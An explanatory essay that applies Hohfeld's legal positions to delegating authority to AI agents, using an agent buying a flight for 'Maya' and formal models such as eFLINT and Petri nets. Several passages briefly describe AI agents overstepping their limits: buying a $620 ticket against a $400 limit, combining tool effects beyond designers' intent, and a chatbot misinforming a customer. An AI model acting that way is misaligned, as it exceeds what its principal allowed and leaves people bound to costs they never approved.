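# Hohfeldian claims, powers and immunities as a framework for delegating authority to AI agents

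## Hohfeld's eight legal positions and how they describe delegation

Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) was an American law professor who thought that lawyers reached bad conclusions because they used the word "right" for several different things. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he proposed eight basic legal positions to replace it. One of his examples was agency, the area of law in which one person acts for another. Agency is also the natural place to start with AI agents, which are software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone by using tools, websites or other services.

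People who build and use AI agents often say that an agent "has access" to an account or "is authorized" to buy something. Either phrase can mean that the website accepts the agent's token (a digital credential that lets its bearer in), that the user has agreed and so has no grounds for complaint if the agent goes ahead, that a purchase by the agent will oblige the user to pay, or that the website owes the user a duty to let the agent in. Any of these can be true while the others are false. Engineers use "authorization" more narrowly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates authentication, which confirms who an entity is, from authorization, which determines its permissions. This distinction doesn't settle what legal effect a permission has against a seller or a website. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a conflict of this kind, in which a user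 lets an AI agent use account privileges the user already holds, but the platform (the company whose website or accounts the agent uses) insists that the account holder use them by hand. The user and the platform can both use the word "authorized" truthfully and still disagree about whether the platform must let the agent act.

### The eight positions

Hohfeld thought formal definitions of his positions were unsatisfactory, "if not altogether useless". He instead arranged them in two lists, one of correlatives and one of opposites, and then worked through cases. The table combines his two lists with short definitions and everyday examples that are not his.

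| Position | What it means for the person who has it | Correlative (the other person's position) | Opposite (what the same person then lacks) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes this person a duty | Duty | No-right | Sam borrowed $20 from you until today. You have a claim that Sam pay. |
| Duty | This person must do something, or refrain from it, for someone else | Claim | Privilege | Sam must pay you. |
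| Privilege | This person has no duty to refrain | No-right | Duty | Your host offers you cake. You may eat it. |
| No-right | This person has no claim that the other refrain | Privilege | Claim | Your host can't complain when you eat it. |
| Power | This person can change someone's legal position by an act | Liability | Disability | A neighbor offers you a bike for $100. By accepting, you create a contract. |
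| Liability | Someone else can change this person's legal position | Power | Immunity | The neighbor will owe you the bike if you accept. |
| Immunity | The other person cannot change this person's legal position | Disability | Liability | A stranger can't sell your bike to somebody else. |
| Disability | This person lacks the power to make the change | Immunity | Power | The stranger's "sale" leaves you the owner. |

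A correlative is the same relation seen from the other person's side. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it. Each relation holds between two people, so when somebody asserts a right, we can always ask whom it is against.

A person has exactly one of two opposite positions toward a given party regarding a given act. For example, you have either a claim that Sam pay you today or a no-right. Schlag (2015), in *How to Do Things with Hohfeld*, remarks that giving the same party both for the same act would be nonsense.

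A privilege to do something rules out only a duty *not* to do it, so a person can have both a privilege and a duty to do the same thing. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has promised a neighbor that he will walk onto his own land. As regards that neighbor, the landowner has both a privilege and a duty to enter.

Put more exactly, for any two people X and Y:

- X has a claim that Y do something exactly when Y has a duty to X to do it.
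- X has a privilege to do something, as regards Y, exactly when X has no duty to Y to refrain from it.
- X has a power to make some change in Y's legal position exactly when Y has a liability to that change.
- Y has an immunity from that change exactly when X has no power to make it.

Hohfeld's eight positions come from two basic ideas, duty and power. Each can be affirmed or denied, and viewed from the side of either party, which gives four positions per idea. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) sorts them into the same two families, one about what people must or may do and one about the ability to change legal relations.

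Scholars still disagree about what "correlative" means. Hohfeld called a claim and its duty "equivalent", and Schlag treats each as another way of stating the other. According to *Hohfeld at the Crossroads*, Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith's introduction to a volume of essays on Hohfeld, David Frydrych holds that the two are not identical and that the idea that each entails the other needs more explanation than Hohfeld gave it. The disagreement seems to make very little difference to the law of delegation, since on either reading every claim comes with somebody's duty.

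The privilege is probably the easiest position to misread, because it sounds like more than freedom from a duty. Hohfeld illustrated it with an example from another professor's book, in which the owners of a shrimp salad tell X, "Eat it if you can, but we don't promise to stay out of your way." X now has a privilege of eating the salad, which means X has no duty to leave it alone and wrongs nobody by eating it. But if one of the owners grips the dish so tightly that X can't get at the food, that owner doesn't wrong X either, because X has no claim against interference.

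People control some of the events that change legal relations. In Hohfeld's account, whoever has paramount control over such an event has the legal power to bring about the change. In his contract example, A mails B an offer to sell a piece of land for $10,000. Once the letter arrives, B can put both of them under contractual obligations by mailing an acceptance. Until then, A doesn't owe B the land and B doesn't owe A the money, but if the land is worth $15,000, B's position is already worth about $5,000.

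For Hohfeld, "liability" means only that somebody else can change your legal position. Of his terms, it is the most likely to mislead modern readers, who will think of damages or blame. He discussed a Virginia statute under which men between 21 and 60 were "liable to serve as jurors". He read the statute as giving them no duty to serve until the litigants and court officers took the steps that called a particular man. A liability can also be pleasant. While a man owns a watch, everybody else has a liability because he can abandon it, which gives them the power to make it theirs, whether they asked for it or not. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) uses the word "exposedness", which is closer to ordinary speech.

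A person has an immunity against someone who has no power to change his legal position. A landowner has an immunity against his neighbors, for example, because they cannot transfer his land. But a sheriff with a court order to sell the land to pay the owner's debts can transfer it, so the landowner has a liability towards the sheriff.

### Agency as a grant of power

Hohfeld compared the appointed agent to the sheriff. If X appoints an agent to sell a piece of property, X has a liability towards that agent instead of an immunity, as regards that property. X keeps its immunities towards everyone else, and towards the agent on anything the appointment doesn't cover. On this reading, X delegates by deliberately giving up a limited part of its protection.

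Hohfeld's main statement on agency comes a few pages earlier in the article, where he wrote that creating an agency involves, among other things, "the grant of legal powers to the so-called agent". For each of those powers, the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, comes under a matching liability. His examples were the powers to convey the principal's property, impose contractual obligations on the principal, discharge a debt owed to the principal, and receive title so that it passes to the principal. He was impatient with the Latin maxim that lawyers used instead, *qui facit per alium, facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts himself). The maxim is a metaphor and doesn't specify who has gained which powers over whom.

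Modern definitions have kept the core of Hohfeld's account. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with a definition in which the principal agrees that the agent shall "have power to affect the principal's legal relations", subject to the principal's right of control. *Understanding Agency* (2019) offers a narrower test, under which a relationship is agency when the agent has a "proxy power", meaning a power to exercise at least one of the principal's *own* powers. This excludes some people whom a looser definition might include, such as a sheriff, who can change a debtor's legal position but uses a power that was never the debtor's. Hohfeld only called the sheriff's power and the agent's comparable, so the proxy test narrows his account without contradicting it.

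Hohfeld called the word "authority" "very ambiguous and slippery in its connotation". He wanted lawyers to distinguish what the principal said, wrote or signed, which he called the "authorization", from the powers and privileges that the law attaches to those facts. Lawyers used "authority" for both, often in the same sentence, and so could go from "she signed the paper" to "he can sell the house" without asking whether any rule connected the two. Similarly, "power of attorney" names a power, but people had come to use the phrase for the document that creates it.

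Hohfeld thought that this could decide cases, and he cited one in a footnote. In *Freeman's Appeal*, an 1897 Connecticut case, a Mrs. Mitchell had signed a guaranty for one of her husband's creditors, which she had no legal capacity to do, and had made her husband her agent to deliver it to a bank in Chicago. Judge Baldwin asked what power the husband had, whereas someone thinking only of the facts would ask how Illinois law treated a delivery made there. Baldwin concluded that Mrs. Mitchell could not get around her own incapacity by appointing her husband, so the place of delivery didn't matter. A Massachusetts court had earlier reached essentially the opposite result in a case of this type, and Hohfeld complained that it had not analyzed the agency at all. One case doesn't prove that clear vocabulary produces good judgments, but the two courts did reach different results, and only one had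 asked about the power.

Other lawyers quickly took up the point. *Distinction Between Servants and Agents*, an early article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, cites Hohfeld and recommends the term "legal power" over "authority" for what an agent has. It also notes that the principal consents to the power itself, but not necessarily to the particular things the agent does, which the principal may not even know about.

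### Maya's flight

Maya tells an AI agent to buy one return flight from an airline for at most $400 by Friday. Whether software can hold any of Hohfeld's positions is a separate and hard question, so suppose for now that she gives the job to a human, Ben. Under agency law, Ben is then her legal agent, meaning that he acts on her behalf and under her control. Agency law also sets the rules about what agents and principals owe each other. Hohfeld never worked through an agent's purchase in this detail, so sorting those rules into his categories is an application of his method.

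Because each relation holds between two people, the triangle of Maya, Ben and the airline comes apart into three pairs. Most of the positions lie between Maya and Ben:

- Ben has a power to commit Maya to a contract for one return flight at $400 or less, until Friday ends. Maya has the matching liability.
- Ben has a privilege to make the booking and to use Maya's card for it. Maya has a no-right that he refrain.
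- Maya has claims against Ben, and he has the matching duties. An earlier version of the agency-law paper, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), lists them: he must act with care and competence, stay within what she has authorized, pass on what he learns, and keep her property separate from his own.
- Ben has a claim that Maya cover his costs, including any legal costs, for what he does within his authority.
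- Maya has a power to call the whole thing off before Ben books. Ben has a liability to lose his power.
- Maya keeps her immunity for everything else. Ben cannot sell her car or commit her to a hotel, and if he tries he is under a disability.

Maya doesn't know which flight Ben will choose, but she has accepted in advance that she must pay for any flight within the three limits. *Distinction Between Servants and Agents* describes this kind of consent.

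The power and the duties also need not begin at the same time. Leow, in *Clarifying mutual consent's role in agency law*, argues that a principal can confer authority without the agent's consent, and that this fully establishes the external side of agency, which is the agent's ability to affect the principal's relations with outsiders. If that is right, Ben has the power to buy once Maya has told him to, even if he hasn't agreed to anything. A duty to look for flights would require something more, such as a promise.

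Maya or the airline may have a power before they have a contract. If the airline's listing counts as an offer, Maya has a power to accept it, which Ben uses for her. If the listing only invites offers, Ben's order is the offer, and the airline gets the power to accept. Either way, once they have a contract at, say, $380, the airline has a claim to $380 and Maya has a duty to pay it. She has a claim to the flight, and the airline has a duty to carry her. A refundable fare also gives her a power to cancel and get her money back. She has no power to lower the price afterwards, so the airline has an immunity against that change.

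Of the three relations, the one between Ben and the airline is usually the most limited. Ben's act creates a contract between Maya and the airline, and lawyers often say that the agent then "drops out", meaning that the airline has no claim on Ben for the fare and Ben has no claim to the seat. *Understanding Agency* notes criticism of treating this as a general rule. Before the booking, Ben has a privilege to take Maya's business elsewhere, and the airline has a privilege not to sell unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. Ben also has the ordinary duty not to deceive. If he lies about Maya's age to get a youth fare, he owes the airline compensation for any loss. That duty doesn't depend on any power he holds. *Distinction Between Servants and Agents* explains such duties as ones the state imposes for a wrong, whatever the wrongdoer intended.

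Now suppose Ben pays $450. He has broken a duty to Maya. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses an agent who overspends by the same $50 and has to pay the difference if the overspending was outside the agent's authority. But that settles matters only between Ben and Maya. The airline's legal relation to Maya is separate, and whether it can hold her to the $450 contract may depend on apparent authority. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, apparent authority rests on what the airline reasonably believed because of something traceable to Maya.

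### Is this only relabelling?

A skeptic will object that Hohfeld's terms tell Maya nothing new. On this view, a lawyer must first work out from cases and statutes whether Ben's purchase obliges her to pay, and if it does, writing "liability" next to her name only adds a label. The legal philosopher Scott Brewer makes a careful version of this objection to explain why so few law professors use a scheme that so many admire. As Balganesh and colleagues summarize him, Hohfeld's analysis depends on ordinary legal reasoning that lawyers have already done, and even professors who have mastered the extra step see little to gain from it.

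Even Arthur Corbin, one of Hohfeld's most enthusiastic early followers, warned in a passage Schlag quotes that legal analysis "does not by itself enable us to tell what the law is". Corbin thought judges look for that in public policy, business custom and the convictions of the community, among other things. So nobody should expect the eight positions to decide whether Maya owes the airline $450. Schlag thinks that Hohfeld offered a method, and that critics who find it inadequate as a theory of property or contract are attacking something Hohfeld never proposed.

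Hohfeld's method can stop a bad inference. The man with the shrimp salad has a privilege of eating it, but it doesn't follow that anybody has a duty to let him reach the dish. Hohfeld caught judges, including Lord Lindley, making this mistake, and it is easy to make with Maya and Ben. By telling Ben that he may book, Maya gave him a privilege as against her. Someone who calls this a "right to book" may conclude that the airline must deal with him, but nothing Maya said could have created that duty. Similarly, Ben breached his duty to Maya by buying the $450 ticket, but that doesn't by itself show that he lacked the power to bind her, so there may still be a contract. In both cases a rule of law has to supply the missing step. Ben McFarlane takes a similar view in his work on trusts, as Balganesh and colleagues report it: legal systems may reasonably differ on the outcome, but Hohfeldian analysis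 still exposes flaws in some of the arguments for it.

Ted Sichelman disputes some of the "errors" Hohfeld found in judges' reasoning. He argues that privileges often come with claims against interference, so a judge who moves from one to the other may have both in mind. Balganesh and colleagues include this among the volume's arguments, along with Frydrych's doubts about accusing judges of fallacies on Hohfeldian grounds. Sichelman's argument seems right as a defense of many judges. It helps less in new situations, where there may be no settled combination of privilege and claim, and anyone who asserts one has to show where the claim against interference comes from.

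Hohfeld wrote that whether a privilege should come with claims against interference is "ultimately a question of justice and policy". A legislature that wants people to be able to shop through agents could give Maya a claim that airlines accept Ben's bookings. One that worries more about fraud could leave airlines free to refuse them, even though Maya's instruction to Ben is the same.

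## Legal power, permission and technical ability

Hohfeld cautioned readers to distinguish a legal power from the physical power to do what exercising it requires, and from the privilege of doing those things. Suppose that X, a landowner, has contracted with Y not to sell the land to Z. X still has the legal power to transfer the land to Z, because a promise to Y doesn't stop X from being the owner. X also has the physical power if nothing prevents X from signing a deed. But X has no privilege as regards Y, to whom X owes a duty not to sell to Z. If X signs, Z can get the land and Y can complain that X broke the contract.

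Legal power and technical ability are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. Lawyers borrowed the word "power" from the physical world, where it means the capacity to do something. Hohfeld thought "ability" was the nearest synonym for a legal power, but computer scientists writing about the distinction today use "ability" for the physical kind. Early law sometimes failed to separate the two. Hohfeld quoted the historians Pollock and Maitland on a time when people could hardly imagine transferring a right without something physical to go with it. The new holder of a pasture right didn't fully have it until he had turned his animals onto the grass. A company does something similar when it treats whoever presents a valid token as its customer.

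### Maya's AI agent

Hohfeld had only people in mind, but his distinction is easy to extend to software. Suppose that Maya gives the flight task to an AI agent instead of to Ben, with the same limits: one return flight, at most $400, by Friday. Until we know whether software can have legal positions of its own, "the agent has the power to bind Maya" can be shorthand for "a purchase through the agent obliges Maya to pay". We can then ask three questions about any purchase:

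- **Ability:** Can the agent get the order through, with the tools, login and card it has?
- **Permission:** Is the agent free to place the order, as far as Maya is concerned?
- **Power:** If the order goes through, does it oblige the person it names as the buyer?

The answers can combine in eight ways. The table leaves out the case where all three are "no".

| Ability | Permission | Power | Example |
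|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent buys a $380 ticket on Thursday. Maya owes the fare and has no complaint. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent buys a $620 ticket. Maya may owe the airline $620, although she had set a limit of $400. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Maya asks the agent to book a seat for her friend Tom at his expense. The website takes the order, but Tom never agreed to anything, so he doesn't owe the fare. |
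| Yes | No | No | A thief copies the agent's token and orders a ticket in Maya's name. The website accepts the order, but Maya ordinarily has no contract. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The airline's website blocks automated browsers. An order would bind Maya, but the agent can't place one. |
| No | Yes | No | Maya says that the agent may accept a free upgrade. The airline never offers one, so there is nothing to accept and no button to press. |
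| No | No | Yes | Maya calls off the task and deletes the agent's login, but doesn't tell the airline, which has often taken its orders. Another order might still bind her, but the agent can't send it. |

The $620 ticket resembles X's sale to Z. As with Ben's $450 ticket, the order can bind Maya through apparent authority, because the airline never saw her limit. Her complaint is then against whoever is responsible to her for the agent's conduct, perhaps its provider.

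Maya could try to prevent the purchase in three ways. If she tells the agent not to spend more than $400, she removes only its permission and has to hope the language model obeys. If she tells the airline about the limit, the airline can hardly still believe that she agreed to $620, so she probably removes the agent's power too. If she gives the agent a card that declines any charge above $400, she removes its ability to pay $620 with that card, whatever the airline believes. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt describe a similar choice for the organizer of an automated auction. The organizer can block forbidden bids before they arrive, or change the definition of a valid bid so that they arrive but have no effect.

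The stolen token mostly raises a problem of proof. The airline's software cannot distinguish the thief's order from a real one, because both come with a valid token. Hohfeld distinguished operative facts, which change legal relations, from evidential facts, which only help to prove that something else happened. His example was a written contract that someone produces in court. The obligation arose when one party delivered the contract to the other, so in court the document is only evidence of that delivery, even though it looks like the thing that created the obligation. Similarly, an "order confirmed" entry in the airline's log is evidence that somebody sent a valid token. A court would still have to ask who sent it and whether Maya had done anything that made her answerable for the order.

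### Formal theories of permission and power

Logicians have been turning Hohfeld's positions into formulas since at least the 1960s, when Kanger and Kanger began the work now known as the theory of normative positions. Lindahl and many others continued it. The version in *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* has one operator for action and another for duties that one person owes to another. In slightly simplified notation:

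- E(a) p means that a sees to it that p is true.
- O(a→b) E(a) p means that a has a duty to b to see to it that p is true.
- ¬O(a→b) ¬E(a) p means that a has no duty to b to refrain from doing so. This is Hohfeld's privilege.

If a is the agent, b is Maya and p is "Maya has a ticket", the third formula means that the agent may buy the ticket as far as Maya is concerned. Powers are harder to write down because formulas like these describe the duties that exist at one moment, while a power concerns how someone's act would change those duties. Some logicians therefore call powers "higher-order" positions.

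In *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), Jones and Sergot gave an influential account of how an act can make such a change. They proposed that, within an institution, one act can count as another. An institution here is any legal system, organization or informal group with its own rules. Raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid, and banging the table with a mallet at a formal meeting may count as closing the meeting. As Artikis and colleagues explain, banging the table and closing the meeting are different acts, and the first brings about the second only if the person with the mallet has the power to close the meeting. Similarly, clicking "Buy" and buying a ticket for Maya are different acts, and the click becomes her purchase only under a legal rule.

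Having a power doesn't settle whether someone is permitted to use it. Artikis and colleagues note that some groups permit their members to use every power they have, but they find no fixed relationship between power and permission in general. It can be useful to forbid an act and still treat it as valid if someone does it. The law treats X's sale to Z this way, and may treat the $620 ticket the same way.

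Computer scientists were applying Hohfeld to software agents in the 1990s. Krogh published *The Rights of Agents* in 1996. Two years later, Huhns and Singh explained Hohfeld's terms in a magazine column, *Agent Jurisprudence*, using two software agents, Alice and Bob. If Bob owns some files, he has the power to give Alice a privilege to read them, but he doesn't necessarily have the power to revoke it. Huhns and Singh hoped that such concepts would help to define and test what agents must do when they deal with each other, but they knew of no working system on the web that used them. The column doesn't discuss technical ability, although Alice could have a privilege to read the files and still be technically unable to open them.

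Later programs did include powers, but some represented very little of the concept. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticize a 2010 model by Oren, Luck and Miles that gives each power a list of the roles that can use it. For example, the list might let any professor oblige a student to write a conference paper. The model records who has the power, but a reader can learn what having it means only from the English description of the list. Jones and colleagues accept that programmers must simplify, but want them to start from a full analysis of the concept, because otherwise nobody knows what the simplification has left out.

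The programming language eFLINT, which expresses laws, contracts and other norms in a form that a computer can execute, distinguishes ability, permission and power. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes 11 software systems that use eFLINT, one of them in regular operation, and illustrates the language with an auction. A line of code makes raising a hand, a physical action, count as placing a bid, an institutional action, while an object is on display. Conditions on the physical action limit what a bidder can do, and conditions on the institutional action limit what the bidder may do. Bidding on a watch opens at 100 and rises by 20 with each bid. After five raised hands, the last of them Bob's, the auctioneer ends the bidding, which gives Bob a duty to pay 180. The auctioneer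 therefore has a power over Bob in Hohfeld's sense.

Since the third version of eFLINT, from 2023, an action takes effect even if the person had no permission to perform it, and the program records a violation. van Binsbergen and colleagues made this change to separate permission from power. It suits the $620 ticket, since the program could record both that Maya owes the fare and that the agent broke her instructions. It is less suitable for the mallet, because under the language's ordinary rules a bidder who triggered the auctioneer's closing action would also create a duty to pay, with a violation on the record. For Artikis and colleagues, a closing by somebody without the power would have no effect on the auction. A programmer can get that result in eFLINT by adding a condition. Since the language allows both results, somebody has to decide, for each kind of act, whether doing it wrongly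 makes it ineffective or only a breach.

### Checking power against ability

*Anchoring Distributed Agency* observes that today's AI agents reflect surprisingly little of this research. One exception is *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, October 2026), which sets out a way to find mismatches between what agents can do and what they have the power or duty to do. In one of its examples, a person is legally free to move around a building, but the building's barriers never let them out. The paper also cites a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the platform Hugging Face to illustrate how agents with permission to use certain tools may combine the effects of those tools to get further than the designers intended.

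Marino and colleagues' main example involves an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell, and a creditor of the broker. A reported dispute over a *Star Wars* Lego collection inspired it. To keep the example simple, they assume that the creditor can seize the goods if the broker goes bankrupt, and that bankruptcy ends the broker's power to sell. They don't present these assumptions as real consignment law.

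The first part of the model, the operational net, describes only what can physically happen. It is a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and actions in which counters, called tokens, mark the conditions that currently hold. An action is possible when the conditions it needs have enough tokens. Performing it uses up some tokens and puts new ones elsewhere. Each action has a list of the agents who can perform it. In this example, the owner can instruct the broker to sell and can terminate the arrangement. The creditor can make the broker bankrupt and then seize the goods. Only the broker can sell, and only if the owner has given the instruction, the arrangement is still active and the goods are still there.

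Such a net can also show how much depends on each agent. An earlier paper by Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, modeled a job with three steps, in which three agents could do the first two steps and only one could do the last. On the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a participant makes the difference between success and failure, that agent scored 1 and the others scored 0. The score measures only ability, so an agent could score 1 without permission to do anything.

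The second part is the institutional state, a list of the powers and duties that exist at a given moment, such as "the broker has the power to sell".

**The rules.** The third part links the other two by specifying which powers and duties begin or end when somebody performs an action. If I is the current list, the new list is (I \ ended) ∪ begun: remove whatever the action ends, then add whatever it begins. The example has these rules:

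| What happens | What begins | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| The starting position | The owner's powers to instruct and to terminate, the broker's power to sell, the creditor's power to make the broker bankrupt | |
| The owner instructs the broker | The broker's duty to sell | The owner's power to instruct |
| The broker sells | | The broker's duty to sell |
| The owner terminates | | The broker's power to sell, the owner's power to terminate |
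| The creditor makes the broker bankrupt | The creditor's power to seize the goods | The broker's power to sell, the creditor's power to make the broker bankrupt |
| The creditor seizes the goods | | The creditor's power to seize |

With these parts in place, a computer can follow every possible order of events and compare the net with the list after each one. Marino and colleagues look for three kinds of mismatch:

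- An **illegitimate ability** is an action that an agent can perform now without having a power that covers it. It arises if the owner instructs the broker and the creditor then makes the broker bankrupt. The broker has lost the power to sell, but the goods are still in the shop and nothing physical stops the sale.
- An **ungrounded power** is a power whose holder can't use it now or in any possible future. It arises when the broker sells the goods. The rules end the duty to sell but not the power to sell, so the broker keeps a power over goods that are gone.
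- An **ungrounded duty** is a duty whose holder can't perform it now or in any possible future. It arises if the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has given the instruction. The broker still has a duty to sell them.

Before the owner gives any instruction, the broker has a power to sell but can't use it yet. This isn't a mismatch, because the instruction may still come. However, a power counts as grounded even if the chance to use it is remote. If an airline's website blocked Maya's agent nine times out of ten, the agent's power to book would still count as grounded.

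The rules also produce a situation that none of these labels describes. After the instruction and the bankruptcy, but before the seizure, the broker has a duty to sell but no power to sell. The model flags the broker's ability but not the duty, because its test for duties depends only on whether the holder is able to perform the action. A duty to sell without the legal power to do so seems at least as awkward as a duty to sell goods that are gone.

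Marino and colleagues prove that changing the rules cannot take away an illegitimate ability. Whether an action is possible depends only on the counters and on who can perform it. The rules change neither, so any sequence of actions that is possible under one set of rules is possible under every other. A designer could remove the mismatch by giving the agent the missing power, but Marino and colleagues reject this unless there is an independent reason for it, since otherwise it may simply legalize a mistake. The remaining option is to change the net so that the agent can no longer act. A new rule can, however, end ungrounded powers and duties. The same division applies to AI agents. Maya can end her agent's permission by telling it to stop, but its old credentials may keep working until someone disables them.

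Marino and colleagues repair their example by making the sale, the termination and the bankruptcy all use up the same counter, so that only one of them can happen. Each also ends the broker's power and duty to sell. This removes every mismatch, but partly by making it impossible for the broker to go bankrupt after a sale. The designer of a software system can often take away an AI agent's tools, but cannot prevent a real broker from going bankrupt after a sale.

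The model also does not separately determine whether an act done without power has its intended legal effect, as Marino and colleagues state. If the bankrupt broker sells the Lego anyway, the model marks the goods as sold and ends the broker's duty, as it would for a proper sale. "Illegitimate" therefore doesn't mean void, and the model doesn't determine whether the buyer owns the Lego. Similarly, it would represent the thief with Maya's token as able to place an order without having the power to bind her, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay for the ticket.

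The test from Marino and colleagues would be useful to Maya, though they don't discuss shopping. Suppose her agent had the power to buy only one flight and has bought the $380 ticket. If it still has her login and card, it can buy another flight, which is an illegitimate ability. The designer could find this problem before anyone used the agent, because the number of situations to check is finite as long as the numbers of counters and positions are limited. A card number that works only once would fix the problem.

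The same test would miss the $620 ticket if apparent authority gives the agent the power to bind Maya to that purchase, because the agent's ability to buy the ticket would then match a legal power. The model includes duties to act but no duties to refrain, so it cannot represent Maya's instruction not to spend more than $400.

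## Whether an AI agent can hold powers or owe duties

When Maya's AI agent buys the $380 ticket, Maya owes the airline $380. A lawyer could say either that the software has a legal power and used it, as Ben would, or that Maya used her own power to make contracts, with the software as her tool.

The choice between the two explanations makes no difference for this ticket, because Maya owes the fare on both. It matters more when something goes wrong. Maya has a claim against Ben if he ignores her limit or takes a secret commission, but if she uses software and it cannot owe her anything, any claim she has must be against someone else.

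### Whose power is it?

Hohfeld wrote that a power belongs to whoever has paramount control over the event that changes legal relations, and by control he meant the "volitional control" of human beings. On that wording, software cannot hold a power.

It is less obvious that Maya has the power instead. She decided to buy a flight, but neither she nor anyone else chose the 7:10 on Thursday morning. However, an insurer can promise to pay if hail ruins a crop, even though it doesn't control the hail. If hail then ruins the crop, the insurer owes money, but nobody would think the hail had a power over the insurer. Similarly, Maya can exercise her power by starting the agent, and its output then only determines which flight she has bought.

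This works for any flight within Maya's limits. It works badly for the $620 ticket, since she tried to rule it out. If she owes the fare anyway, it must be for a reason other than her choice, such as apparent authority. The provider, the company that supplies and runs the agent, also has a good deal of control, since it can give the model instructions that Maya never sees and replace the model overnight. To apply Hohfeld's word "paramount", we have to compare Maya's control with the provider's, but the word doesn't give us a way to do that.

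The law doesn't have to follow Hohfeld's definition. On Jones and Sergot's account of institutional rules, a legislature could provide that an order from registered software counts as accepting an offer. Maya and the airline would owe each other the same things whether the legislature assigned that power to the software or to the user. Who holds a power therefore seems to make little practical difference. Who holds a duty does matter, because somebody has to perform it and answer for a breach.

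### What the Restatement requires

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American agency law that courts widely follow, defines agency as a relationship between two "persons" in which one agrees that the other will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Kolt explains in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that a person here can be an individual, an organization, a government, or any other entity with the legal capacity to have rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program is therefore "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

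Software fails both requirements, but its inability to consent may be the lesser obstacle. If Leow is right that a principal can confer authority without the agent's consent, that inability prevents software only from taking on duties that depend on agreement, and doesn't by itself stop Maya from giving it a power. The lack of personhood is harder to get around, although it depends on a choice by lawmakers. Corporations have legal capacity because laws gave it to them, and software lacks it because no law has done the same. Comment e describes the law as it was in 2006 and doesn't show that the law has to stay that way.

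Kolt notes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the Restatement cites only one article to support its position and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. John Fischer, for example, argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer and a human agent alike when a principal uses them in the same way.

Scholars still disagree about whether agency law can apply to AI agents. Matthew Scherer argues that it already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes go against their instructions, so it can handle programs that do the same. Anthony Bellia thinks that nobody would recognize a person and a bot as principal and agent. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

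Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks that agency law stops being useful at that point. A principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. The more independently an AI agent behaves, the more often it will do something that nobody authorized, and under agency law the software would then be responsible. This seems a serious problem for the compromise. An airline that cannot hold Maya to a contract can usually claim against Ben for acting without authority, but software has no money to pay such a claim.

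### Tools, duty-bearers and "non-personal agents"

Law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are tools and that the companies behind them should be responsible for them. Software cannot consent to a relationship with a human. It also does not worry about lawsuits or lost pay, and agency law relies on such worries to control how human agents behave.

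Desai and Riedl also fear that companies will blame their software to escape responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give him. Before a Canadian civil tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, but Desai and Riedl expect more companies to make the same argument if people keep attributing independent agency to software. In a dispute over access to accounts, a US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has described an AI assistant as a tool.

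The Air Canada case supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Making software responsible would let a company escape liability only if the law also released the company. Agency law doesn't generally release a principal because a human agent is responsible. An agent who commits fraud is personally liable, and the principal may be liable as well. A legislature could therefore impose a duty on software without reducing the company's liability.

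In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. They also want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law for their users. They call an agent that would obey any order, however illegal, an "AI henchman".

If an AI agent had a duty not to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have a matching claim against the agent. A court or an auditor could use that duty as a standard for judging the agent's conduct. But if the agent broke in, the hospital could not collect damages from software that owns nothing. The agent's duty would be worth little to the hospital unless a person or company also had a duty to pay for the breach.

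In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also assign responsibility to humans, but on different grounds. They accept that AI systems aren't legal persons and have no minds in any conventional sense, but argue that courts can still treat some of their acts as intentional. Courts have always inferred intent from conduct or imputed it to somebody, and have sometimes treated it as a useful fiction. Gervais and Nay would separate a system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct. The law would treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute their acts to identifiable human principals under existing rules for agents, employees, corporations and electronic contracts.

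Attribution works well for powers. The agent's click counts as Maya's acceptance, and nobody has to decide whether the agent has a power of its own. Attribution is less useful for Maya's claims. Attributing the agent's conduct to her makes her answerable to the airline, but gives her no claim against anyone when the agent serves her badly. She would have such a claim only if the law also attributed that conduct to the provider, at least as between the provider and Maya.

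### What Ben would owe

Ben is a fiduciary, so he must put Maya's interests ahead of his own in everything connected with the job. Under the Restatement, he may not profit secretly from the purchase, take the airline's side in it, or use Maya's information for his own purposes. He owes this duty of loyalty in addition to his duties to be careful, follow her instructions and keep her informed. Because Ben owes her loyalty, Maya doesn't have to tell him not to take a commission for booking a worse flight.

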